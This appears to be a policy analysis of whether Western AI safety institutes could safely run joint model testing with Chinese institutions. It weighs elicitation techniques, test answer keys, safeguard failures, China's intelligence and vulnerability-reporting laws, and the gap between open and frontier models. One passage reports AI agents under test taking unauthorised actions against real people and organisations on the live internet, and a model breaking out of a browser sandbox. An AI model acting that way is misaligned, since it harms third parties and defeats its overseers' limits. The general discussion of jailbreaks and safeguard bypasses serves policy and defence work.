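### How a testing technique becomes an improvement

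Elicitation is the part of a test most likely to help a developer directly. The usual example is the instruction to "think step by step", which gets a model to write out intermediate results and build on them instead of answering at once. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study, notes that this instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks and remains valuable in testing. Some developers have since added it to the standing instructions (system prompts) that their reasoning models receive before a user's request.

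A developer can also make such a gain permanent. Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of hard problems when asked plainly and 20% with a better prompt. The developer gives it 10,000 of these problems with the better prompt, keeps the roughly 2,000 correct answers, and trains the model to give them in response to the plain question. Asking plainly would have produced only about 200 correct answers to train on. After training, the model may do well without the better prompt.

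*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes a behaviour more likely when the model can already produce it, from creation, which widens the range of behaviours it can produce. The security objection requires only that joint testing reveal elicitation techniques. If a Chinese model can already do something dangerous once in fifty attempts, a technique that makes it succeed half the time would significantly help anyone who wants to use the model for that purpose.

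Many of the techniques that raise scores are publicly known, however. One is to let the model work for longer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it could compare them over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

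Better scaffolds also help. These are programs built around a model that let it use tools or break a task into parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public set of software tasks by almost 40% in late 2024, although the advantage had shrunk in the most recent tests. Developers outside AISI had built those scaffolds, so they were not secrets the institute needed to protect.

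The valuable techniques are unpublished and work on more than one company's models. A technique that works only on Claude would be of little use for a Chinese developer's own model.

A joint test could also help China even if no American model were involved. In July 2026 AISI published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that AISI had not pursued elicitation specific to those models and had probably underestimated them slightly. If British specialists spent weeks getting the best out of a Chinese model in a joint test, the Chinese colleagues watching would learn how to improve a Chinese product.

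### Tests as development targets

Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a good numerical test of a dangerous ability could help someone build that ability into a model. A developer with two versions of a model can run the test on both and keep the one that scores higher. An automatically marked test is even more useful because the developer can train a model on it. A hacking test of this kind, for example, supplies both the tasks and the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

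Partial credit makes a test especially useful for training. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed on "The Last Ones", an AISI practice network that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. If the test recorded only complete takeovers, a developer would have one success and nine identical failures to learn from. Counting steps distinguishes a run that stalls at step 5 from one that reaches step 25, so the developer can reward progress in almost every attempt during training.

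Some tests of this kind are already public. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Moonshot can run this test itself. A week after the model's release, the two governments published online the number of tasks in which each model reached each stage of an attack, a breakdown Moonshot's engineers would find useful. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe stage, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

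A private test also becomes less useful to its owner once developers start training on it, because a high score may then reflect practice rather than ability. OpenAI faced a related problem with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards that it published with its September model. Six days after publication, it revised the card to clarify which tests of the model's behaviour it had built after training. An institute that gives its best private test to any partner, foreign or not, therefore risks losing a working measure, even if no dangerous model results.

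Bucknall and colleagues point out that training towards a test can also be useful if the test measures safety. If Chinese companies competed to do well on a sound test of whether a model refuses to help with weapons, people outside China would benefit too.

### Secret knowledge in the answer key

An examiner has to know the correct answers to grade a model's answers about weapons. The choice of questions also reveals information, because specialists tend to ask about the steps where they expect people to fail. In a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, the correct answers may be classified, which would make the answer key classified too. Adan and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping such methods among governments that already share intelligence.

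Biology tests raise the same problem. In one type of AISI test, models write instructions for laboratory procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses. AISI marks the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing, so the marking guide is partly a list of what a working procedure needs. AISI has also checked in a laboratory that some of the instructions work. It does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse.

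Some questions in a private biology test are harmless. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology, which include questions on general knowledge, laboratory techniques and experimental design. Someone with a good textbook could answer many of these. The sensitive part might be a few dozen items, which an institute could remove before sharing the rest.

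Whether a hacking test contains secrets depends on its design. A practice network with invented weaknesses contains no information about any real company, and ExploitBench relies on flaws that are already public. But if testers ask a model to look for new flaws in real software, the test produces secrets as it runs. That would be a particular concern with a Chinese institute, because China has a rule on reporting software flaws to the state. A practice network modelled on a real electricity company would also show where that company is vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues similarly point out that estimating the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure can require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

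Tests of reliability, bias and performance in different languages rarely have this problem. Evaluators need a law library to check whether a model has invented a court case, and doctors who speak both languages to check whether its medical advice is worse in Swahili than in English. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation could be especially useful for multilingual testing, because no country has all the necessary knowledge of languages and cultures. The United States and China might disagree about what counts as bias, but that would only make a common test harder to write.

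### What each kind of finding is worth to a rival

Findings range from a one-word verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold to transcripts thousands of pages long, which record everything the model wrote and did during a test. Scores measure how often the model succeeded or how far it got. Descriptions of safeguard failures explain how testers got the model to do something it should have refused. The table ranks these types of finding by their likely value to three kinds of user, with 1 as the most valuable. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured that value.

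| Finding | Rival developers | Military planners | Hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1: material for training | 1: how an attack unfolds and where it stalls | 2: methods to copy |
| Description of a safeguard failure | 2: a way to collect unfiltered answers | 4: little about the model's strength | 1: a way to misuse the model |
| Score | 3: the size of the gap to close | 2: an estimate of the model's strength | 3: a hint about which model to seek out |
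| Verdict | 4: proof that the ability is achievable | 3: a rough warning | 4: a vaguer hint |

The conclusion of a risk evaluation gives away very little. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and explained in general terms that the model had broken out of a browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. A Chinese general could infer from the announcement that his networks needed better protection, but he could not use it to build a similar model.

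A score is more informative, especially when it covers several models. The American and British institutes combine results from many hacking tasks on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. A planner could use such scores to compare American and Chinese models. But the figures would not show how either would fare against a real military network, because AISI's practice networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, says the results do not settle whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

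Scores also go out of date quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not finish a second practice network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second network in 3 of 10.

Transcripts are more useful than scores because they contain the work that produced the score. A Chinese developer could use them for distillation, and a planner could see which defences slowed the model down. They can also be very long. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for The Last Ones, so ten attempts could use up to a billion. That total may count text the model rereads at each step, so the transcripts could be much shorter. It is still a lot of material from a single exercise, given that the September accusation concerned billions of tokens gathered over nearly two years.

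Some transcripts would also expose people who had nothing to do with the test. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action on the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs of the same hacking challenge, an agent targeted real people or organisations. AISI published these counts and a total of 19 such actions, but the full transcripts would presumably identify the targets and show what the agents did to them.

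Working details of how to defeat a model's safeguards can be the most damaging finding for their length. Knowing only that a model has some weakness adds little, since AISI wrote in its December 2025 report that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The details are more useful the harder they were to find. For some kinds of request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to defeat one model's safeguards as another's, although the two models came out only six months apart. A hacker given the details could skip that effort, as could a developer like Zhipu, which Fable's safeguards had defeated.

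The details of a fault are useful only to someone who can access the model, and usually only until the developer fixes the fault. They matter most when the model is on general sale and the fault has not yet been fixed.

### What governments and developers already publish

AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in April 2024. Inspect can put questions to a model, let it use tools, hold longer exchanges with it and use another model to mark its answers. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and published parts of the system behind its own evaluations in June 2026. A Chinese institute can download all of this. Bucknall and colleagues think software such as Inspect probably carries no risk of exposing sensitive national information. Joint work on Inspect would give Chinese testers some influence over its development and perhaps some practical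 advice, but little else they don't already have.

AISI also publishes some of its methods for getting better results. It released a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 and research on an automated way to produce jailbreaks against the best-defended systems in February 2026. Publishing the jailbreak research is hard to reconcile with the view that governments must keep all knowledge of safeguard failures from China. A general technique is less useful right away than a working bypass for a named product, but it can stay useful for longer.

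The April report on Mythos Preview shows where AISI drew the line for a model that was not on general sale. It published:

- success rates at four levels of difficulty, including 73% on expert hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025;
- the number of attempts at each task and the token limits;
- the length of The Last Ones and the time a human would need for it, about 20 hours;
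- the average progress of Mythos Preview (22 of 32 steps) and of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 (16 steps);
- the model's failure on the second practice network, and the part where it got stuck;
- the defences that the practice networks lacked, and AISI's expectation that a larger token budget would raise the scores.

It left out of the report:

- the hacking tasks themselves and their solutions;
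- transcripts of the attempts;
- the prompts and the scaffold it had used;
- any account of how well the model's safeguards worked.

Not all of the omitted material is secret. AISI refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of The Last Ones, and a short report would leave out transcripts for length alone. Even so, the report fits the ranking above, since it gives scores and a general judgement about the danger but leaves out transcripts and anything about safeguard failures.

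The joint report on Kimi K3 went slightly further. It stated publicly that safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting to develop attacks, but it did not describe what the testers had typed. The American and British institutes evidently thought they could warn the public without giving hackers instructions.

An advocate of exclusion can reply that published reports are a poor guide to what the institutes know, because the institutes choose what to publish. This reply has some merit. According to the UK government, AISI's findings also inform its daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, who presumably see more than the public does. China would expect the same if it joined as a full partner. The published record can show that some kinds of information are safe to share, because a government has already released them, but not that the unpublished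 information is safe.

### Where the first premise holds

Joint testing would pass on useful information if it revealed unpublished elicitation techniques that work across models; answer keys for chemical, biological and nuclear tests; undisclosed flaws in real software; transcripts of dangerous tasks; or safeguard failures that the developer has not yet repaired. A rival could use any of these without much further work.

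The objection is weaker for private hacking tests built on invented vulnerabilities. Access to them would save a Chinese developer time, but a developer with good security specialists could build its own tests or start from ExploitBench. The objection is also weaker for an unreleased model's scores. Chinese planners would learn something new from them, but usually only a few weeks before the developer or an institute published similar figures. If nobody published any, the advantage would last much longer.

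The premise does not hold for testing software, tests of reliability and language, published scores, or verdicts given without supporting details. An exchange of testing practices like the one Bessent expected could consist entirely of such material. Officials could explain how many attempts they make at each task, how they set token limits and how they check that a low score is genuine, without sharing any biology questions or the wording of a jailbreak.

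## Whether a Chinese institute could keep results from the military

The objection's second premise is that a Chinese institute would pass what it learned to developers or the armed forces. How likely that is depends on which institution takes part and what the Chinese government can require of it.

### CnAISDA and its members

CnAISDA, an association of Chinese institutions, is the body most likely to represent China. It had eight members when it appeared in February 2025, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes what most of them do.

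| Member | Position | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | think tank inside the industry ministry | tests models, guides an industry alliance |
| CCID | centre under the industry ministry | serves government and industry, has a military-industry arm |
| Shanghai AI Lab | government-backed laboratory | tests models, does research to support Chinese AI companies |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | government-backed laboratory | develops and tests models |
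| Institute of Automation | part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI research, including safety and governance |
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's contact point | AI research, policy advice to the government |
| Peking University | university | research on aligning AI with human values |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | research institute | co-hosted CnAISDA's launch |

A row without defence work does not show that the member does none.

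It is unclear which part of the government sponsors CnAISDA. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly champions it, wrote that it had government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and AI Frontiers found the same later that year. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

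CnAISDA may have hired people since, but on this evidence it has no laboratory of its own that could be kept separate from the military. Its members would have to do the testing. If CnAISDA shared the results with all eight members, the results would reach institutions with very different ties to the state.

CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab look best placed to do the work. CAICT runs a testing platform called Fangsheng, which checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. One of its tests apparently checks whether models appeal for rights of their own. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench covers subjects closer to those of the American and British institutes, including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory published a wider study of frontier risks in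 Chinese and foreign models, using Inspect, the British institute's free software. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' tests is sometimes unclear.

BAAI is the member most obviously open to US objections, because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, effective 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice doesn't give the evidence. The legal threshold for a listing is also fairly low, since a "significant risk" of future involvement in harmful activities is enough.

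BAAI called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and said the decision to list it had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Singapore, a founding member of the Network, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. So at least one friendly government has considered some cooperation with BAAI acceptable, although it may have decided this before the listing.

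CCID says it offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn military-civilian innovation into products. Singer and colleagues found little connection between CCID and AI, and suggested that it might have been included to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development interests. It would have no obvious role in a joint test, so leaving it out would do little harm.

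### Military-civil fusion and the intelligence law

Military-civil fusion is a broad policy, not a specific legal duty on a laboratory to hand over its test results. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says the policy underpins China's cyber operations. It says the military's cyber branch could at the time mobilise civilian data centres and militias of skilled civilians from telecommunications companies, cybersecurity firms and universities.

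This is evidence of what the military can call on in cyber operations, but it does not show how often the military draws on civilian AI safety research or whether a university laboratory could refuse. The policy is partly meant to overcome barriers between civilian and military institutions, yet those who expect an institute to pass on results deliberately tend to treat it as if it already worked everywhere. Still, a joint test of hacking skills would fall within cyber operations, where the commission found the policy at work.

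The National Intelligence Law of 2017 comes closer to imposing a legal duty. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help. The law does not mention AI or require anyone to volunteer information.

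Its reach is disputed because its wording is general. On a narrow reading, "in accordance with the law" limits what the agencies can ask for, and Article 8 requires them to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. On a broad reading, those limits mean little because an institute could not challenge a request in an independent court. The broad reading seems safer for anyone deciding whether to share a secret, particularly with an institute that depends on the state for its funding and its leaders' careers.

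Evidence of how the agencies use the law is much harder to find, partly because the duty of secrecy would discourage an institute from disclosing a request. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the agencies rarely ask. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would presumably want to read the findings of a joint test, because its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

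### The rule on reporting software flaws

The rule on software flaws is more specific, and there is better evidence of what happens under it. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, traced how a report can travel from a company to an intelligence service:

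1. A company discovers a flaw and reports it to the industry ministry's platform within 48 hours.
2. The ministry shares the report with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC gives its technical partners access through its own database. They include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

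CAICT, one of the Chinese institutions best qualified to test models, has a role in the reporting system that worries American officials. It is one of four organisations that help oversee the ministry's platform, and in 2019 it hired two companies to build parts of the system.

A report is valuable to hackers until the company patches the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that companies took an average of nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018–2019. If a company reported a flaw after two days and patched it after nine, the ministry would know about it for a week before the patch, and some flaws take much longer to patch.

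There is some evidence that Chinese agencies use such reports for attacks. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the Ministry of State Security had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. Those flaws came from an older, voluntary database. After the 2021 rule took effect, Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso note that Microsoft had less than a year of data, too little to establish a trend.

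CNCERT/CC published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 in its database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, but only ten in 2022. Researchers may have found fewer flaws, but a more likely explanation is that reports were no longer reaching the companies that could fix the flaws. One foreign company said that it reported its own flaws to the ministry and received no reports in return.

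The platform also has a defensive use. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch is available. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm who can read which reports, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in.

It is less clear how far the rule would apply to joint testing. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says the two-day deadline applies to vendors, while the congressional commission wrote that researchers must report their discoveries too. The Chinese authorities have interpreted the rule broadly at least once. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba didn't make.

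An institute that used an AI model to find new flaws in real software should therefore expect to have to report them. It might not have to report a way to get past a model's safeguards, because that isn't obviously a flaw in a network product, but the industry ministry could decide that it is one. The institute would also have trouble sharing its discoveries, since the rule prohibits disclosure to foreign entities, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. In a joint search for new flaws, the Chinese testers could be free to tell their government what they found but not their American partners.

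This is a strong reason to keep undisclosed flaws out of any joint test, but it does not apply to practice networks with invented weaknesses.

### Why relay is not automatic

Chinese institutions differ in their ties to the military, and CnAISDA was somewhat selective about its members. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, named the head of Peng Cheng Lab as a possible leader of a Chinese institute, but warned that the laboratory's close military links could make his involvement awkward abroad. Peng Cheng Lab was not among the eight members announced three months later. Elmgren and Guest do not explain its absence, which may have had nothing to do with those links.

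Given these differences, a foreign government could invite Shanghai AI Lab or a university group to a project and leave out BAAI and CCID. That would reduce the risk but not remove it. The intelligence law applies to AI ethics professors as well as defence contractors. All the members are also subject to state supervision, as DigiChina notes, and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials.

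BAAI responded to the blacklisting by saying that its research is publicly accessible (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Much of what Shanghai AI Lab has learned about testing is also public. If a project's results will be published anyway, it matters little whether a Chinese participant shares them with the military first. However, the worry about joint testing concerns unpublished results, and publishing research openly does not show that an institute could keep other results secret.

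Another reply is that the Chinese state would not necessarily use its power to demand information every time. Intelligence services have limited staff and would have little use for most test results. An institute that wanted to keep its foreign partners would have a reason to resist such demands, and a sensible official might decide that one batch of transcripts was not worth losing years of cooperation. Singer and colleagues think that some of the people behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, which would give them another reason to protect the arrangement.

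I would not expect such restraint to hold for the most valuable material, though.

An agency that requests results in only one case in a hundred will choose that case deliberately. It is most likely to ask for a working method of defeating an American model's safeguards, or for a way to attack software that the US government uses. The rarity of requests is therefore much more reassuring about routine scores than about findings that would do real damage.

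### Whether outsiders could check a separation

A Chinese institute could promise to keep a joint testing team apart from its other work. It might give the team its own office and computers, bar anyone with a defence contract from joining, and log every time someone opened a file. Foreign partners could check some of this by visiting the office, inspecting the logs and interviewing staff. From abroad, they could also read procurement notices, patents and lists of co-authors, which sometimes reveal military work. Cary and Del Rosso learned about CAICT's 2019 contracts from a public procurement notice.

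None of these checks would detect a conversation, a photograph of a screen or a secret request from an intelligence officer. The institute's director might not know about these either. A separation that prevents careless sharing between departments may not stop the state that funds the institute from obtaining its results.

Partners could try to detect leaks by marking what they share. For example, they could give each institute a version of a private set of test questions with a few different invented facts in it. If a Chinese company's model later repeated the facts from the Chinese institute's version, the company had probably trained it on the leaked questions. This method might detect a leak to a company that releases its models, but it would rarely detect one to the military, because outsiders can't question the military's systems. Detection would also come too late to recover the information.

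Recorded Future's work on the State Security database shows that checking from a distance can work, but that the body being checked can remove the evidence. The company found the suspicious delays using only public dates. After it published its findings, the ministry deleted the historical data from its website, according to Cary and Del Rosso.

A foreign government could verify that an institute had set up a separate team, but not that the team's results stayed within it. For sensitive findings, the safer assumption is that the Chinese government can read whatever the institute receives.

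### Beijing's version of the objection

Chinese officials could make the same argument about CAISI, the US testing centre. If Beijing gave CAISI access to an unreleased Chinese model, they would have good reason to expect the results to reach the Pentagon, because CAISI chairs TRAINS, the taskforce on national security testing that includes the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. The US government has announced that its testers and its military work together, while critics of China have to infer from laws and institutional ties that test results would reach the Chinese military.

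Security officials gained more influence over CAISI in 2026. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI and the British institute still published their joint report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that summer.

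By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who opposes global governance of AI. On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

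The centre is poorly placed to resist such pressure. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. In April the administration hired a director and removed him within days. Jay Clayton, the head of national intelligence, now leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

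Beijing could also object that the US government has its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use. Recorded Future says the procedure generally favours disclosure, and American researchers have no general duty to report flaws they find to the government. But CAISI is part of the government, so the government would immediately know about any flaw CAISI found in Chinese software.

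Outsiders know much more about who controls CAISI than about who sponsors CnAISDA, because American journalists and members of Congress have publicly questioned CAISI's independence and former officials have described its internal arrangements to the press. This openness makes the American ties easier to see, but it would not keep the Pentagon from learning a Chinese model's weaknesses. The comparison also does not refute the American objection, since each government can be right to distrust the other's institute.

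Chinese officials and scholars have mostly voiced suspicions about access and control. When Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA in February 2025, she wrote that "few can see much promise" while geopolitical tensions overshadow scientific collaboration. She also defended China's open models against the closed systems of leading Western companies, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect. On that view, a scheme built around secret access to closed American models would be testing the wrong kind of model.

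AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* reports that Xi Jinping spoke against overstretching the concept of national security in July 2026. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reads this argument as aimed mainly at American chip controls, so it is only indirect evidence of Beijing's view of testing. Chinese authorities also accuse American intelligence agencies of hacking Chinese universities and research institutes to steal military research, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors*. The accusation comes from CNCERT/CC, which also passes reports of software flaws to a State Security office.

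Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded in September 2026 to warnings from American AI researchers. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," he said, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He called for "true multilateralism", with the United Nations in the main role. Guo did not mention CAISI, but a testing scheme designed in Washington would be hard to reconcile with that position. Bessent's talk of spreading American values through the guardrails also gives Beijing some reason to see American safety proposals as an attempt to set the rules.

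## How much China would gain, and what exclusion costs

Even if a Chinese institute passed on everything it learned from joint testing to China's developers and armed forces, exclusion would protect only what they could not learn from published work, released models, their own research or theft. Often, joint testing would only let them learn something sooner than they otherwise would.

The chance that Chinese spies could steal an American developer's files reduces what China would gain from being given them. If theft were certain to succeed, sharing the files would add little, and poor security at American companies would become an argument for cooperation. But theft can fail, and stolen material may be incomplete, so estimates of China's gain should account for the probability of theft. If spies have a one in five chance of getting a document, withholding it still protects four-fifths of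 its expected value.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between Chinese and American models roughly shows what China can already do without joint testing. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. *How far behind are open models?*, discussed below, finds almost the same gap for recent years when it counts only Chinese open models as when it counts all open models.

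Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. The gap in scores averaged 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

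Epoch thinks these figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Some of that difference may come from the testing, since evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and faulty hosting can lower scores.

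In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer practice networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the practice networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also says the results do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

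A newer estimate is slightly less favourable to China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its hacking index in October, was six to seven months behind. The model's developer, Zhipu, had said in August that it beat Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Both claims could be true, because a model that wins on one benchmark can still trail on a combined index, which is the better guide to general hacking ability.

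Even with a four-month lag, a particular American secret could keep its value for more or less than four months, because a Chinese developer might already know the technique or might never discover it. The lag also reflects whatever Chinese companies have gained from distillation. It is still useful for judging the stakes, because AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If joint testing shortened a five-month lag to four, defenders would lose a fifth of that time.

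### If testing starts six weeks before release

Suppose a Chinese institute gets access to an American model six weeks before its release, though the real period would depend on the developer and the model. China would learn anything that ordinary queries reveal at most six weeks early, because customers can ask the same questions once the model is on sale. A Chinese developer that used the early access to start distilling the model would also finish at most six weeks sooner.

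The table shows how much of the lag such a head start could remove, counting four months as 17 weeks and seven months as 30 weeks.

| Testing starts | Share of a four-month lag | Share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before release | 12% | 7% |
| 6 weeks before release | 35% | 20% |
| 12 weeks before release | 71% | 40% |

These are upper limits, which assume that the institute would relay everything immediately and that its test outputs would be as useful as the much larger quantity distillers collect after release. The effect on the lag would probably be far smaller. Still, longer tests carry more risk, and testers have good reasons to want more time.

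A model's unfiltered answers and any findings that an institute withholds stay private after the model's release, so access to them could remain valuable after that date. China's advantage from unfiltered answers would last until a Chinese developer built a comparable model, which it could run without safeguards. That can happen fairly quickly. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did. But it was much less reliable, and the strongest American models got 11.5 steps further on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

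Chinese hackers can also do a lot with the models they already have. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Unfiltered access to an American model would add little for work of that difficulty. The gain would come from harder tasks, which only the American models can do reliably.

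### Relative gain

A government may refuse an exchange that benefits both sides because it expects its rival to benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern about relative gains. One way to write the leader's view of a deal is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is what the leader gains, *W* is what the rival gains, and *k* is how much the leader minds losing ground. If joint testing were worth 5 to the United States and 10 to China, *U* would be 5 − 5*k*. The United States would accept if *k* were below 1 and refuse if it were above.

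A lead can make a government more or less willing to talk. In May, Bessent said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was ahead, according to Avcioglu (2026). On that view, a comfortable lead makes small losses tolerable. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security in August, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy takes a harder line. He wants the United States to work with its allies to test Chinese models and to "go on offense" against Chinese developers through tighter export controls. Anyone with that aim would count almost any help to Chinese developers as a loss.

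The usual reply is that a rival's accident can also harm the country in the lead. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an argument by the academics S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as badly as the COVID pandemic. Bessent gave a related reason for the talks when he said they were meant to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

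This reply works best when the harm would fall on both countries about equally. Suppose joint testing also made a disaster less likely, and the lower risk was worth 20 to each country. The United States would then gain 25 and China 30, and the United States should accept unless *k* were above 5. But if the disaster would mostly hurt China, the lower risk might still be worth 20 to China but only 10 to the United States. The United States would then gain 15 and China 30, and the United States would again refuse at any *k* above 1. That calculation counts avoiding a disaster in China as a Chinese advantage, which few officials would want to defend in public.

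Joint testing would also have to make the disaster less likely. If the danger comes from a Chinese model, testing that model is more likely to help than giving Chinese testers access to an American one.

### Washington can already test Chinese models

The United States does not need Beijing's permission to examine a Chinese open-weight model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers downloaded the model from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers, without sending requests to the Chinese developer's systems. As of August, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security.

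China has no equivalent way to examine an unreleased American model. Its institutes can download American open-weight models and may be able to query some commercial ones, but they cannot get the developers to switch off the commercial models' safeguards. For its hacking tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards disabled, which required the developers' cooperation.

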